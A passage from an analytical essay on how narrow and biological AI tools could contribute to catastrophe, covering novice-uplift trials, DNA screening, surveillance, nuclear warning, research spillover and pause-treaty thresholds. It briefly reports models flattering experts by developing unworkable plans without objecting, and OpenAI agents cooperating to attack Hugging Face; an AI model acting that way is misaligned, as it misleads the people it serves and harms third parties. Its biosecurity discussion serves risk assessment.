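of finding at least one that works. A low success rate is therefore only a small obstacle when testing is quick and harmless, as it is with viruses that kill bacteria in a dish. It is a much bigger obstacle for a virus that is supposed to spread among people, because a dish can't show whether it would.

The result has other limits as a guide to danger. The team had given the models extra training on one very well-studied virus, whose genome has only about 5,400 letters, and on thousands of its relatives. The working designs were still close relatives of natural viruses. Many human viruses have longer genomes, and they also have to survive an immune system. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that the study nevertheless raised concern about similar work on the smaller viruses with pandemic potential. The concern seems reasonable, since nobody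 had designed a whole working genome with generative AI before.

Evo 2's developers had anticipated part of the problem and trained it without viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They found that the model did poorly on such viruses, but they also released its weights. Later in 2025, outside researchers trained it further on human viruses and found that this restored some of the missing ability. Leaving out data can thus protect a model that people reach only through a company's website, because the company controls any further training, but it protects a downloadable model only against people who can't or won't retrain it.

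### What novices could do in a laboratory

LLMs are very good at answering questions about laboratory work, though doing that work, such as keeping cells alive, takes more than good answers. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22% on parts of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%.

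*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether LLMs' answers help novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a Massachusetts non-profit, ran the trial between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading LLMs, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the people judging their samples did not know who had used AI.

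Four participants with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The LLM group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting the rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of a positive effect at 86%. The LLM group also got further through the procedures, with a higher success rate than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The clearest benefit was in growing human cells, where 69%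 succeeded with LLMs and 55% without, and those with LLMs succeeded about six days sooner.

Small advantages on individual tasks could in principle add up. If each of three independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become

$$1.42^3 \approx 2.9$$

times as likely. The model's own estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32. The tasks weren't independent, because someone who is careful and persistent tends to do well at all of them, and some tasks were open only to people who had finished an earlier one.

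The trial had too few successes to rule out an important effect, so it doesn't prove that chatbots don't help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to complete the core sequence. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

It does give some idea of why the help was limited. The models often produced genetic sequences that looked plausible but were wrong, and novices couldn't tell. Participants who used LLMs heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

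### Better answers and unsteady hands

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The LLMs often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

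The study is weaker than the laboratory trial in some respects. One group had only ten people, each of whom alternated between working with and without LLMs, and the other had 47, most of whom did a single task. But the two results are compatible, because AI can give a beginner an expert's answer to a written question without giving them an expert's laboratory skills or the judgment to notice a bad answer.

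Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a user who needs the model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Expertise only partly solves this problem. In Anthropic's own tests, biologists with doctorates worked faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments when they had Mythos or Opus, two of the company's strongest models, but every plan still contained a mistake that would have made it fail in practice. When an expert suggested something unworkable, the models tended to develop the idea instead of objecting.

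Planning tests can't show whether the experts would have found those mistakes at the bench. Finding such mistakes is a large part of what experts do, so the tests may understate what an expert could achieve. A laboratory trial with experts would be more informative than one with novices, but harder to run. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the people behind the Active Site trial explains that expert teams are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. A realistic test might also break the treaty against biological weapons.

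The 1.42 figure is also specific to one generation of models and users. The novices used models from mid-2025, and several stronger ones came out before Active Site published. Joe Torres, who led the trial, told Hindustan Times that the newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026, which may give a better estimate.

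### Why developers added safeguards anyway

In 2025, three leading developers treated new models as potentially dangerous in biology. OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High capability", which under its policy means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning in the company's framework.

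Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI called its decision precautionary because it lacked "definitive evidence", and that Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In an Anthropic trial, models without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for acquiring a bioweapon, but the trial was small and tested only planning.

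The novice trial doesn't contradict these decisions, because the companies had asked whether they could exclude serious uplift, and an interval reaching 2.62 doesn't exclude it. But the trial makes the most alarming reading of the test scores less plausible. According to the METR post, the trial's results surprised most of the experts and forecasters whose predictions the team had collected, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

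Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was making the stronger claim that the later model Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. Anthropic has reasons both to advertise its model and to be cautious about it, so outside tests would be more convincing. But if Anthropic believes its claim, it can hardly rely on a trial of models from a year earlier.

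The METR post argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because filters take months to develop. This seems right for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can later loosen a filter that turns out to be unnecessary.

### The steps between a design and a catastrophe

Someone who has a dangerous design must still obtain materials, make the agent, find out whether it works and release it.

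| Step | How it can fail | What AI may change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Most new designs do nothing | Design tools can produce many more candidates |
| Materials | Suppliers may refuse an order or report it | Little, since the main obstacle is other people |
| Laboratory work | Small mistakes ruin weeks of effort | LLMs gave modest help in the 2025 trial |
| Testing | Success in a laboratory doesn't guarantee an effect on people | Models can predict some results, with errors |
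| Delivery | The agent may not survive, spread or stay secret | There is very little public evidence |

The Active Site trial covered only part of this. Its organisers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to run the process from end to end. No public study has tested whether AI could help someone produce an agent reliably on a large scale.

If someone has a 10% chance at each of the five steps, the overall chance is one in 100,000, and a perfect design raises it only to one in 10,000. The calculation is less comforting for a capable organisation. Suppose a state laboratory has an 80% chance at every step except design, where its chance is 5%. Its overall chance is

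$$0.05 \times 0.8^4 \approx 2\%.$$

If AI raises the 5% to 50%, the total becomes about 20%. Design tools matter most to people who lack only a design.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare. It tried and failed to make biological weapons, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* uses the cult as its example of an attacker with moderate resources, between ordinary individuals and states. A group like this might gain the most from an LLM, because it can already do some of the work but lacks particular skills. But one case is not enough to show which skills AI would have supplied.

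### Why poison scales worse than disease

A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so its harm grows roughly in proportion to the amount released. In 1984, tens of tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. At 5,000 deaths each, it would take about 160,000 such disasters to kill a tenth of the world's population. An AI system that designed a deadlier poison would reduce the quantity needed, but someone would still have to make it and bring it to people everywhere.

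For existential risk, it matters whether an agent spreads by itself. A contagious disease does so once started, like a computer worm, but chemicals, toxins made by living things, and germs that don't pass from one person to another do not. A model that designs poisons could therefore contribute to a terrible massacre, but it would be very unlikely to contribute to extinction.

Even a severe pandemic would probably stop short of extinction. In the simplest model of an epidemic, people mix at random and nobody changes their behaviour. If each case would cause $R_0$ others when everyone is susceptible, the share of people $z$ who are eventually infected satisfies

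$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}.$$

For $R_0 = 3$, $z$ is about 94%. If the disease killed everyone it infected, which hardly any disease does, about 480 million of the world's eight billion people would survive. The epidemic ends before it reaches everyone because too few uninfected people remain to sustain it. In real populations, fewer people would be infected because some live on remote islands and frightened people stay at home. If staying at home halved $R_0$ to 1.5 from the start, the share infected would fall to about 58%.

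Grey and Segerie list engineered pandemics among catastrophes from which humanity could recover. They mention an argument that civilisation could collapse and never be rebuilt, but say that its author considers this extremely unlikely. But the evidence for recovery comes from natural diseases, and an engineered one might behave differently. The chance of extinction is probably very small, but it is hard to estimate because nobody can responsibly run the experiment.

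Recovery also depends on whether others take advantage of the survivors. After 1492, European diseases killed a very large share of the people in the Americas. Many Indigenous peoples survived but lost control of their future, because the colonists who had brought the diseases were there to take their land. A pandemic could likewise do more lasting damage if a hostile government or AI system were ready to exploit it. The AI system would already have to be general and capable, but a narrow biological tool could give either one the means to cause the pandemic. A weapon that killed far fewer than everyone might then be enough for an existential catastrophe.

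### Structure prediction

AlphaFold covers the same subject as the riskiest tools but does a different job. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists can use to look for places where a drug might attach. *Role of AI in empowering and redefining the oncology care landscape* describes how researchers used AlphaFold's database of structures to develop a possible drug for liver cancer.

People can rarely work out how to make a disease worse from a protein's shape. Structure prediction doesn't generate new genomes or show whether a modified virus would spread. It does help protein designers choose which candidates to make, and some designers could have bad intentions. But this help is indirect, and it is small next to the benefit to the many scientists who use the predictions. AlphaFold 3 is a harder case because people can also adapt it to design proteins.

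The risk from a tool that proposes new proteins on request depends on the proteins. One that designs enzymes for washing powder adds little to anyone's ability to cause a pandemic. Google DeepMind allows only selected researchers to use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that attach to chosen targets. "Biological AI" is therefore too broad a category to call safe or dangerous, and a risk assessment has to consider what each tool can produce and who can use it.

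### What access limits can achieve

A 2025 index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to sort the tools in this way. It rated leading biological tools by how dangerous their capabilities were and how easily people could get them. Bengio and colleagues cite its main results: 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Together, the figures mean that about

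$$0.23 \times 0.615 \approx 14\%$$

of the leading tools were both highly misusable and free for anyone to copy. The rating rests on expert judgment about possible misuse, so it doesn't show that anyone has used these tools to cause harm. A separate survey of 375 biological tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. Some of the others may not need any, but 3% is low enough to suggest that most developers had not considered the question.

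Restricting a tool has drawbacks. Small laboratories and poorer countries benefit most from free software, and other scientists can't easily check a model without access to it. Viruses like the ones designed at Stanford might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, and better design could improve the harmless viruses that carry genes into patients' cells. The same research helps with vaccines, antiviral drugs and the early detection of outbreaks, which would protect people from natural diseases as well as attacks.

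Chatbot filters also have a drawback, because dangerous questions are so rare that even an accurate filter can block far more harmless ones. Suppose that ten in every million biology questions are dangerous, and that a filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of a million questions, it would block about 20,000 harmless ones and fewer than ten dangerous ones. Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times, and Anthropic then began giving vetted scientists more access. The same cut in the example above would leave about 3,000 harmless questions blocked. That is a large improvement if the filter still catches the dangerous questions, which only the company can easily check.

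Screening orders for synthetic DNA is less of a burden on science. Companies that make DNA check whether a sequence resembles a known danger and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A design has to be made into physical DNA whichever model produced it, so screening can also protect against misuse of open models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have urged the US government to make screening compulsory, but Congress had not passed a law by autumn 2026.

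Screening can fail as well. Microsoft researchers used AI to design about 76,000 altered sequences of dangerous biological agents and showed that some could get past the screening software then in use. They didn't make any of the sequences, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Before publishing, they helped the screening companies improve the software. The case for screening is that even an imperfect check adds another way to catch an attacker.

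All these measures work better for a model that stays on its developer's servers than for one whose weights are public. Once people have copied a model, its developer can't add a filter or withdraw it after a worrying trial. This is a good reason to test even small biological models before releasing their weights. Design tools can be much smaller than leading LLMs, so limits on training compute could easily miss them.

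The protection these measures give depends on the attacker. A lone novice will probably give up if a chatbot and a DNA supplier both refuse to help. A group like Aum Shinrikyo might look for an open model and a careless supplier, but the search would increase its risk of discovery. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* points out that a state could build its own data sets and train its own model, and no company's access rules would stop it.

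## Indirect contributions to catastrophe

A face recognition network can't take over anything or help anyone make a virus, so on those two routes it is about as safe as a tumour classifier. But a government could use it to identify everyone at a protest, and its developers might invent a training method that somebody else uses in a far more capable system. Being narrow and passive offers a system less protection against contributing to cumulative social harm or to the building of more dangerous AI, because neither depends on what the system could do by itself.

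### Dangers that need no agent

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to identify which long-term dangers remain if we don't think of AI systems as autonomous agents with general abilities. He called the exercise very speculative and listed four concerns: global totalitarianism, war between great powers, misuse, and harm to digital minds.

He worried about economic inequality mainly because it could lead to totalitarianism. AI might make human skills obsolete, as engines did with horses, but as long as poor people keep their political power, they can use it to make the rich share. A small elite with powerful AI could take that power away, and if machines did all the work of controlling people, the elite could shrink to a single ruler.

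His main example of misuse was manipulation. He expected politicians to act quickly against AI that could talk an individual into almost anything, because they would be the first targets. Mass propaganda would be weaker but harder to stop, and it could help an extreme movement gain power. He thought addictive AI would probably be a large public health problem, like heroin, but not a catastrophe.

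The concern about digital minds is that people may one day build AI systems that can suffer, then exploit them on the scale of factory farming. That could be a moral disaster, but it isn't an existential catastrophe as defined here unless humanity also loses its future.

### Harms that build up

Most discussions of existential risk are about a single catastrophic event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and distinguishes it from the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

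Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch nearly everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot because they no longer trust any source of news. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

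A toy model makes the mechanism clearer. Let $D_t$ be the damage society is carrying in month $t$. New disruptions add $s$ each month, and people repair a share $r$ of the existing damage:

$$D_{t+1} = (1-r)D_t + s.$$

If disruptions add $s$ units of damage to society each month and people repair a fraction $r$ of the accumulated damage, the damage levels off at $s/r$. Suppose society breaks down at 40 units. If $s$ is 2 and people repair 10% a month, the damage levels off at 20. If unemployment and distrust cut repairs to 4% a month, the damage rises toward 50 and passes 40, even though no single disruption has become worse.

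Critics could object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This explains well how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, and losing the power grid would also shut down most of the AI that was causing the harm.

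### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control gradually, without a collapse or a triggering event. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. If AI does the work, institutions can drift away from what people want. Drift in one institution can also cause drift in others, for example when companies that have replaced their staff spend the profits on lobbying. Eventually people might be unable to influence anything important, or even to afford food.

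Their best real example of a government that depends less on its citizens is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes. Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, could produce the same kind of state, because the government would no longer depend on its citizens, who would rely on it for income.

Ngo read history differently. Britain ended its slave trade at great expense, although enslaved people had little power to force it to, and he attributed most progress of this kind to the moral concerns of elites, backed by public opinion. If he is right, people could keep their rights even after becoming economically useless, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' reading implies that rights last only while rulers need something in return. Real cases support both readings, but neither has been properly tested, because no society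 has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people's work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The assumption matters a lot to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because if AI stalled after learning to do half of all jobs, people doing the other half could still strike. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from AI that displaces workers to people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and looks after people's needs, which implies that testing each product before release would miss most of the problem.

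The gradual disempowerment argument depends on AI that can replace people at almost everything. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such AI with older machines that took over weaving or arithmetic and left workers free to move to other jobs. Software that shortens radiologists' reading time is like those older machines, so the argument applies mostly to general-purpose systems. The exceptions are narrow systems that replace people whose cooperation rulers need, such as the police.

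### Mass surveillance

Here is how surveillance software might contribute to a permanent catastrophe:

1. A state links its cameras to phone and payment records, and recognition software attaches a name to nearly every record.
2. Other software picks out the people who are organising opposition.
3. Police arrest or threaten them before a movement can form.
4. Machines take over so much of the watching and enforcement that the regime can survive mass refusals by its own officers.
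5. Nothing ever removes the regime, and it or others like it control the whole world.

The early steps are plausible and may not require many arrests. Kasirzadeh cites research suggesting that people censor themselves when they merely believe someone is watching.

The fourth step is much harder, as the fall of East Germany suggests. Its secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million, and in October 1989 they knew a great deal about the opposition. But the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on the crowds, and the regime soon fell. Better cameras would have helped the government little, because it lacked people who would shoot or weapons that could fire without them.

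The last step is the weakest. If a regime has the same chance $q$ of falling each year, its chance of surviving $n$ years is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A regime with a 2% risk of collapse each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century. If surveillance cuts that risk to 0.2%, the regime has an 82% chance of lasting a century, which would be dreadful for several generations, but only a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years. Permanence requires the yearly risk to fall almost to zero and stay there through wars, succession disputes and new inventions. Grey and Segerie likewise class AI-enabled control of hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe that humanity could recover from.

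A face recognition network supplies part of the first step. How much that matters depends on who buys the network and what else it connects to. The same network might unlock a phone or search footage from every camera in a country, so examining the network alone isn't enough to judge its contribution.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

Early-warning software may also be narrow. A network that classifies flashes in satellite images as missile launches or reflected sunlight does much the same kind of job as one that sorts shadows in a mammogram. The steps from such software to catastrophe might be:

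1. A nuclear-armed state uses AI to interpret its warning data or recommend a response.
2. The system reports an attack that isn't happening.
3. Leaders with only minutes to decide believe the report and launch.
4. The other side fires back, and the exchange grows into a full nuclear war.
5. The war kills everyone, or the survivors never rebuild.

More reliable software doesn't necessarily make the third step less likely. Suppose the old system raises one serious false alarm every ten years, and officers recognise 99% of them as false. The chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. A new system halves the number of false alarms, but officers trust it more and catch only 90% of them. The yearly chance is now

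$$0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5\%,$$

which comes to about 22% over 50 years. These numbers are invented, but the danger of misplaced trust is real. In June 1980 a faulty chip made American warning displays show a huge missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. If one AI system had merged all those signals into a single verdict, they might have had no separate evidence to check.

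In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses the use of AI in nuclear command better than its use in warning of an attack, because the person who makes the final decision may have only the software's assessment to go on.

The fifth step is again the weakest. In 2022 Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Their estimate depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which other scientists dispute. Even if the estimate is right, a few billion people would survive, many in countries that had not been attacked. Grey and Segerie list nuclear war among the catastrophes that humanity could recover from. AI in nuclear warning systems is therefore more likely to contribute to the worst disaster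 in history than to an existential one, though nobody knows how well the survivors would do.

An AI system could also contribute to nuclear war without making any mistakes. Countries deter a surprise attack by hiding some of their weapons, for example on submarines, so they can always strike back. Ngo listed the possible loss of this ability among his reasons for concern about great-power conflict. If image analysis became good enough to find the submarines, their owner might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

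### From photographs to language models

Research on a harmless application can also help people build a more dangerous system later. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a harmless network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best competing method.

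AlexNet ran on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games, so gamers had already paid for much of the hardware's development. Its success led other researchers to train large networks on such cards. Their demand gave Nvidia a reason to design chips for AI, and developers now train language models on later versions of those chips.

Vision research also supplied methods. Very deep networks were hard to train until 2015, when researchers at Microsoft had each block of layers add to its input instead of replacing it:

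$$y = x + F(x).$$

Here $x$ is the block's input and $F(x)$ is what it computes. If a block's computation isn't useful, training can push $F(x)$ close to zero, so the input passes through almost unchanged. The researchers used this shortcut, called a residual connection, in an image network with 152 layers. Two years later, Google researchers used it throughout the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's LLMs.

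People and money followed the same path. Google bought the company that AlexNet's three creators had founded, reportedly for $44 million, and one of them, Sutskever, went to work at Google. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, where he led research while it developed the GPT models. Google also bought DeepMind in 2014, which had attracted attention with a program that learned to play Atari games.

Vision research probably made LLMs arrive sooner, but nobody knows by how much, and its contribution is easy to overstate. This history covers one famous success and leaves out thousands of vision papers that had no lasting influence. Other researchers had published a similar shortcut a few months before Microsoft did, and the transformer's central idea, attention, came from work on translation.

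### Using a method and improving it

Suppose a hospital downloads a published image network and trains it further on its own chest scans, using eight rented chips for a week. This takes 1,344 chip-hours, and nobody outside the hospital learns how to build anything new. A developer that trains a large general model on 50,000 chips for 60 days uses 72 million chip-hours, more than 50,000 times as many.

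The hospital has applied a method, which changes what one organisation can do. AlexNet's creators improved one, which can change what everyone who reads the paper can do, including people working on general AI.

Medical researchers sometimes improve methods too. In 2015 a team in Freiburg designed a network called U-Net to outline cells and other structures in biomedical images. Its design later became part of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Image generators are unlikely to take over the world, but U-Net shows that methods invented for medicine can spread to other fields. A technique that corrects for differences between brands of mammography machine will probably stay in medicine, because it has no use elsewhere. It therefore helps to ask whether a new method would work just as well for text, code or training agents.

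### What Critch's ratings measure

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published a survey of ten research areas. He scored each on how much contributions to it would help "existential safety", by which he meant preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was, meaning that it had made too little technical progress, and predicted its neglect score for 2030. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

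| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Predicted neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Multi-agent RL | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

A low score can mean that work in an area makes little difference, or that it could do both good and harm, so these scores don't measure how dangerous an area is. Critch gave agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and decisions, 3/10 because he thought work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, but other work in the area could be misused.

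Multi-agent RL, which trains several agents to interact, scored low because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He saw some value in teaching agents to cooperate, since that might prevent destructive conflicts, but he also worried that machines would cooperate and exclude people. The OpenAI agents cooperated in roughly this way when they attacked Hugging Face.

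Critch gave human-robot interaction 6/10 because he thought that working on it would make more AI researchers think about real people and their vulnerabilities. He also noted that some of this research helps machines deceive people. The score can help a researcher choose a field, but it doesn't measure whether robots are safe.

Preference learning has the lowest score, and perhaps the most surprising, because many people regard it as safety work. Critch argued that it would mostly help companies release products faster, leaving society less time to prepare. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had used people's choices between short video clips to train agents in Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in 2022, which fits Critch's prediction quite well. But developers also use preference learning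 to train models to refuse harmful requests, so its overall effect on risk is hard to judge.

### How much difference the work makes

Almost every technology contributes to AI in some way, even farming, which is why only a material contribution makes an application unsafe. To judge whether a contribution is material, we can ask how much difference a particular piece of work makes, and whether others would do it anyway. In symbols, the difference is

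$$\Delta = P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{the work goes ahead}) - P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{it doesn't}).$$

It can be negative, as it would be for warning software that really did prevent mistaken launches.

Nobody can calculate $\Delta$, but for research there is a rough substitute, which is how much sooner a dangerous capability arrives. Suppose a team finds a general way to halve the cost of training. There is a 90% chance that someone else would have found it six months later, and a 10% chance that it would have taken three years. On average, the team has brought the method forward by

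$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.75 \text{ years}.$$

The hospital has made general AI arrive almost no sooner. Critch's neglect scores are relevant because progress in a crowded field is more likely to happen even without any given contributor.

"Others would do it anyway" is also a convenient excuse. If a hundred researchers each do the work because the other ninety-nine would, it gets done even though together they could have prevented it. One researcher deciding whether to take a job can reasonably compare the world with and without their own work, but a government or a whole profession should compare everyone doing the work with nobody doing it.

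Small risks also add up across many uses. Critch calculates that if AI systems carry out some kind of operation a million times, each one must be about 99.99994% safe for us to be even 55% sure that none of them causes a disaster:

$$0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.55.$$

The hospital's classifier also passes this wider test. If 10,000 hospitals each did the same, they would use about 13 million chip-hours, less than a fifth of the large training run, and wouldn't invent anything that a developer of general AI could use.

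Refusing to supply surveillance technology is more likely to make a difference when few other companies could supply it. A company that refuses to sell ordinary cameras to a repressive government will probably lose the sale to a competitor. But if only two or three companies can link a whole country's records, one refusal might delay a surveillance system for years. Nobody can connect an AI system to a country's nuclear warning network without that government's permission, so the government can't excuse its decision by saying somebody else would have done it.

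## How laws and pause proposals separate permitted from restricted AI

Officials can't calculate how much an AI project raises the chance of catastrophe, so a law needs a criterion that is easier to check. Campaigners and lawmakers have tried four: application (what a system is for), generality (how many kinds of task it can do), training compute (how much arithmetic its training took, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), and measured capability (what it can do in tests). None of these would stop a hospital from using a tumour classifier, but the choice of criterion affects whether a law restricts Go programs, DNA models and drug-discovery software.

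### PauseAI and the proposed treaty

PauseAI would ban the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless somebody can guarantee that they are safe. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any of three conditions:

- It has more than $10^{12}$ weights.
- Its training takes more than $10^{25}$ FLOP.
- People expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

PauseAI exempts cancer diagnosis in a note under this ban, on the grounds that the ban doesn't target narrow systems. It defines neither "narrow" nor "general". PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve training runs for models above a certain size, for example a billion weights, but doesn't say whether narrow systems would need that approval. An ordinary image classifier has a few tens of millions of weights, so with a billion-weight threshold it wouldn't need approval even if narrow systems were covered. The compute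 condition is stricter than the slogan, because GPT-4 would fail it. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model to exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP, and about 30 models had done so by 2025.

MIRI's proposed agreement sets lower limits. Scher and colleagues drafted them as follows in November 2025:

| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| New model, up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free |
| New model, $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
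| New model, above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

Anyone planning a run in the middle band would have to report it beforehand, hand over the code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. The last row exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are free to download, so a treaty could not take them back, but it could stop people from making large changes to them.

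*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is similar to the November report's draft and sets the same FLOP limits. Both drafts name self-driving vehicles and medical technology as possible exceptions, which could go above $10^{24}$ FLOP under supervision. In the website's version, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, so it could pass over American or Chinese objections. In the November report, a technical body grants exceptions instead, and either the United States or China can veto them. The report is also stricter about the middle band. It requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while in the website's version approval is automatic if the agency does not respond within 30 days.

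### Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban based on capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two parts. An AI system qualifies if it has, or people could easily give it, abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The second part resembles MIRI's definition, an AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

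The first part might already cover a product on the market. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, words this part more narrowly, requiring the AI to exceed human performance "across most domains". A system that only equals people wouldn't meet that definition. A court would still have to decide what the domains are before it could apply the test.

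Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A small drug-discovery program could have the first capacity even though it would be within every size limit in the proposed treaty. A poker program that bluffs might count as deceiving humans, at least under the broad definition Park and colleagues use. The bill presumably isn't meant to cover poker programs, since Casar says it wouldn't pause all AI and hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

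The bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it remains in committee. A British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

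### Thresholds in European and American rules

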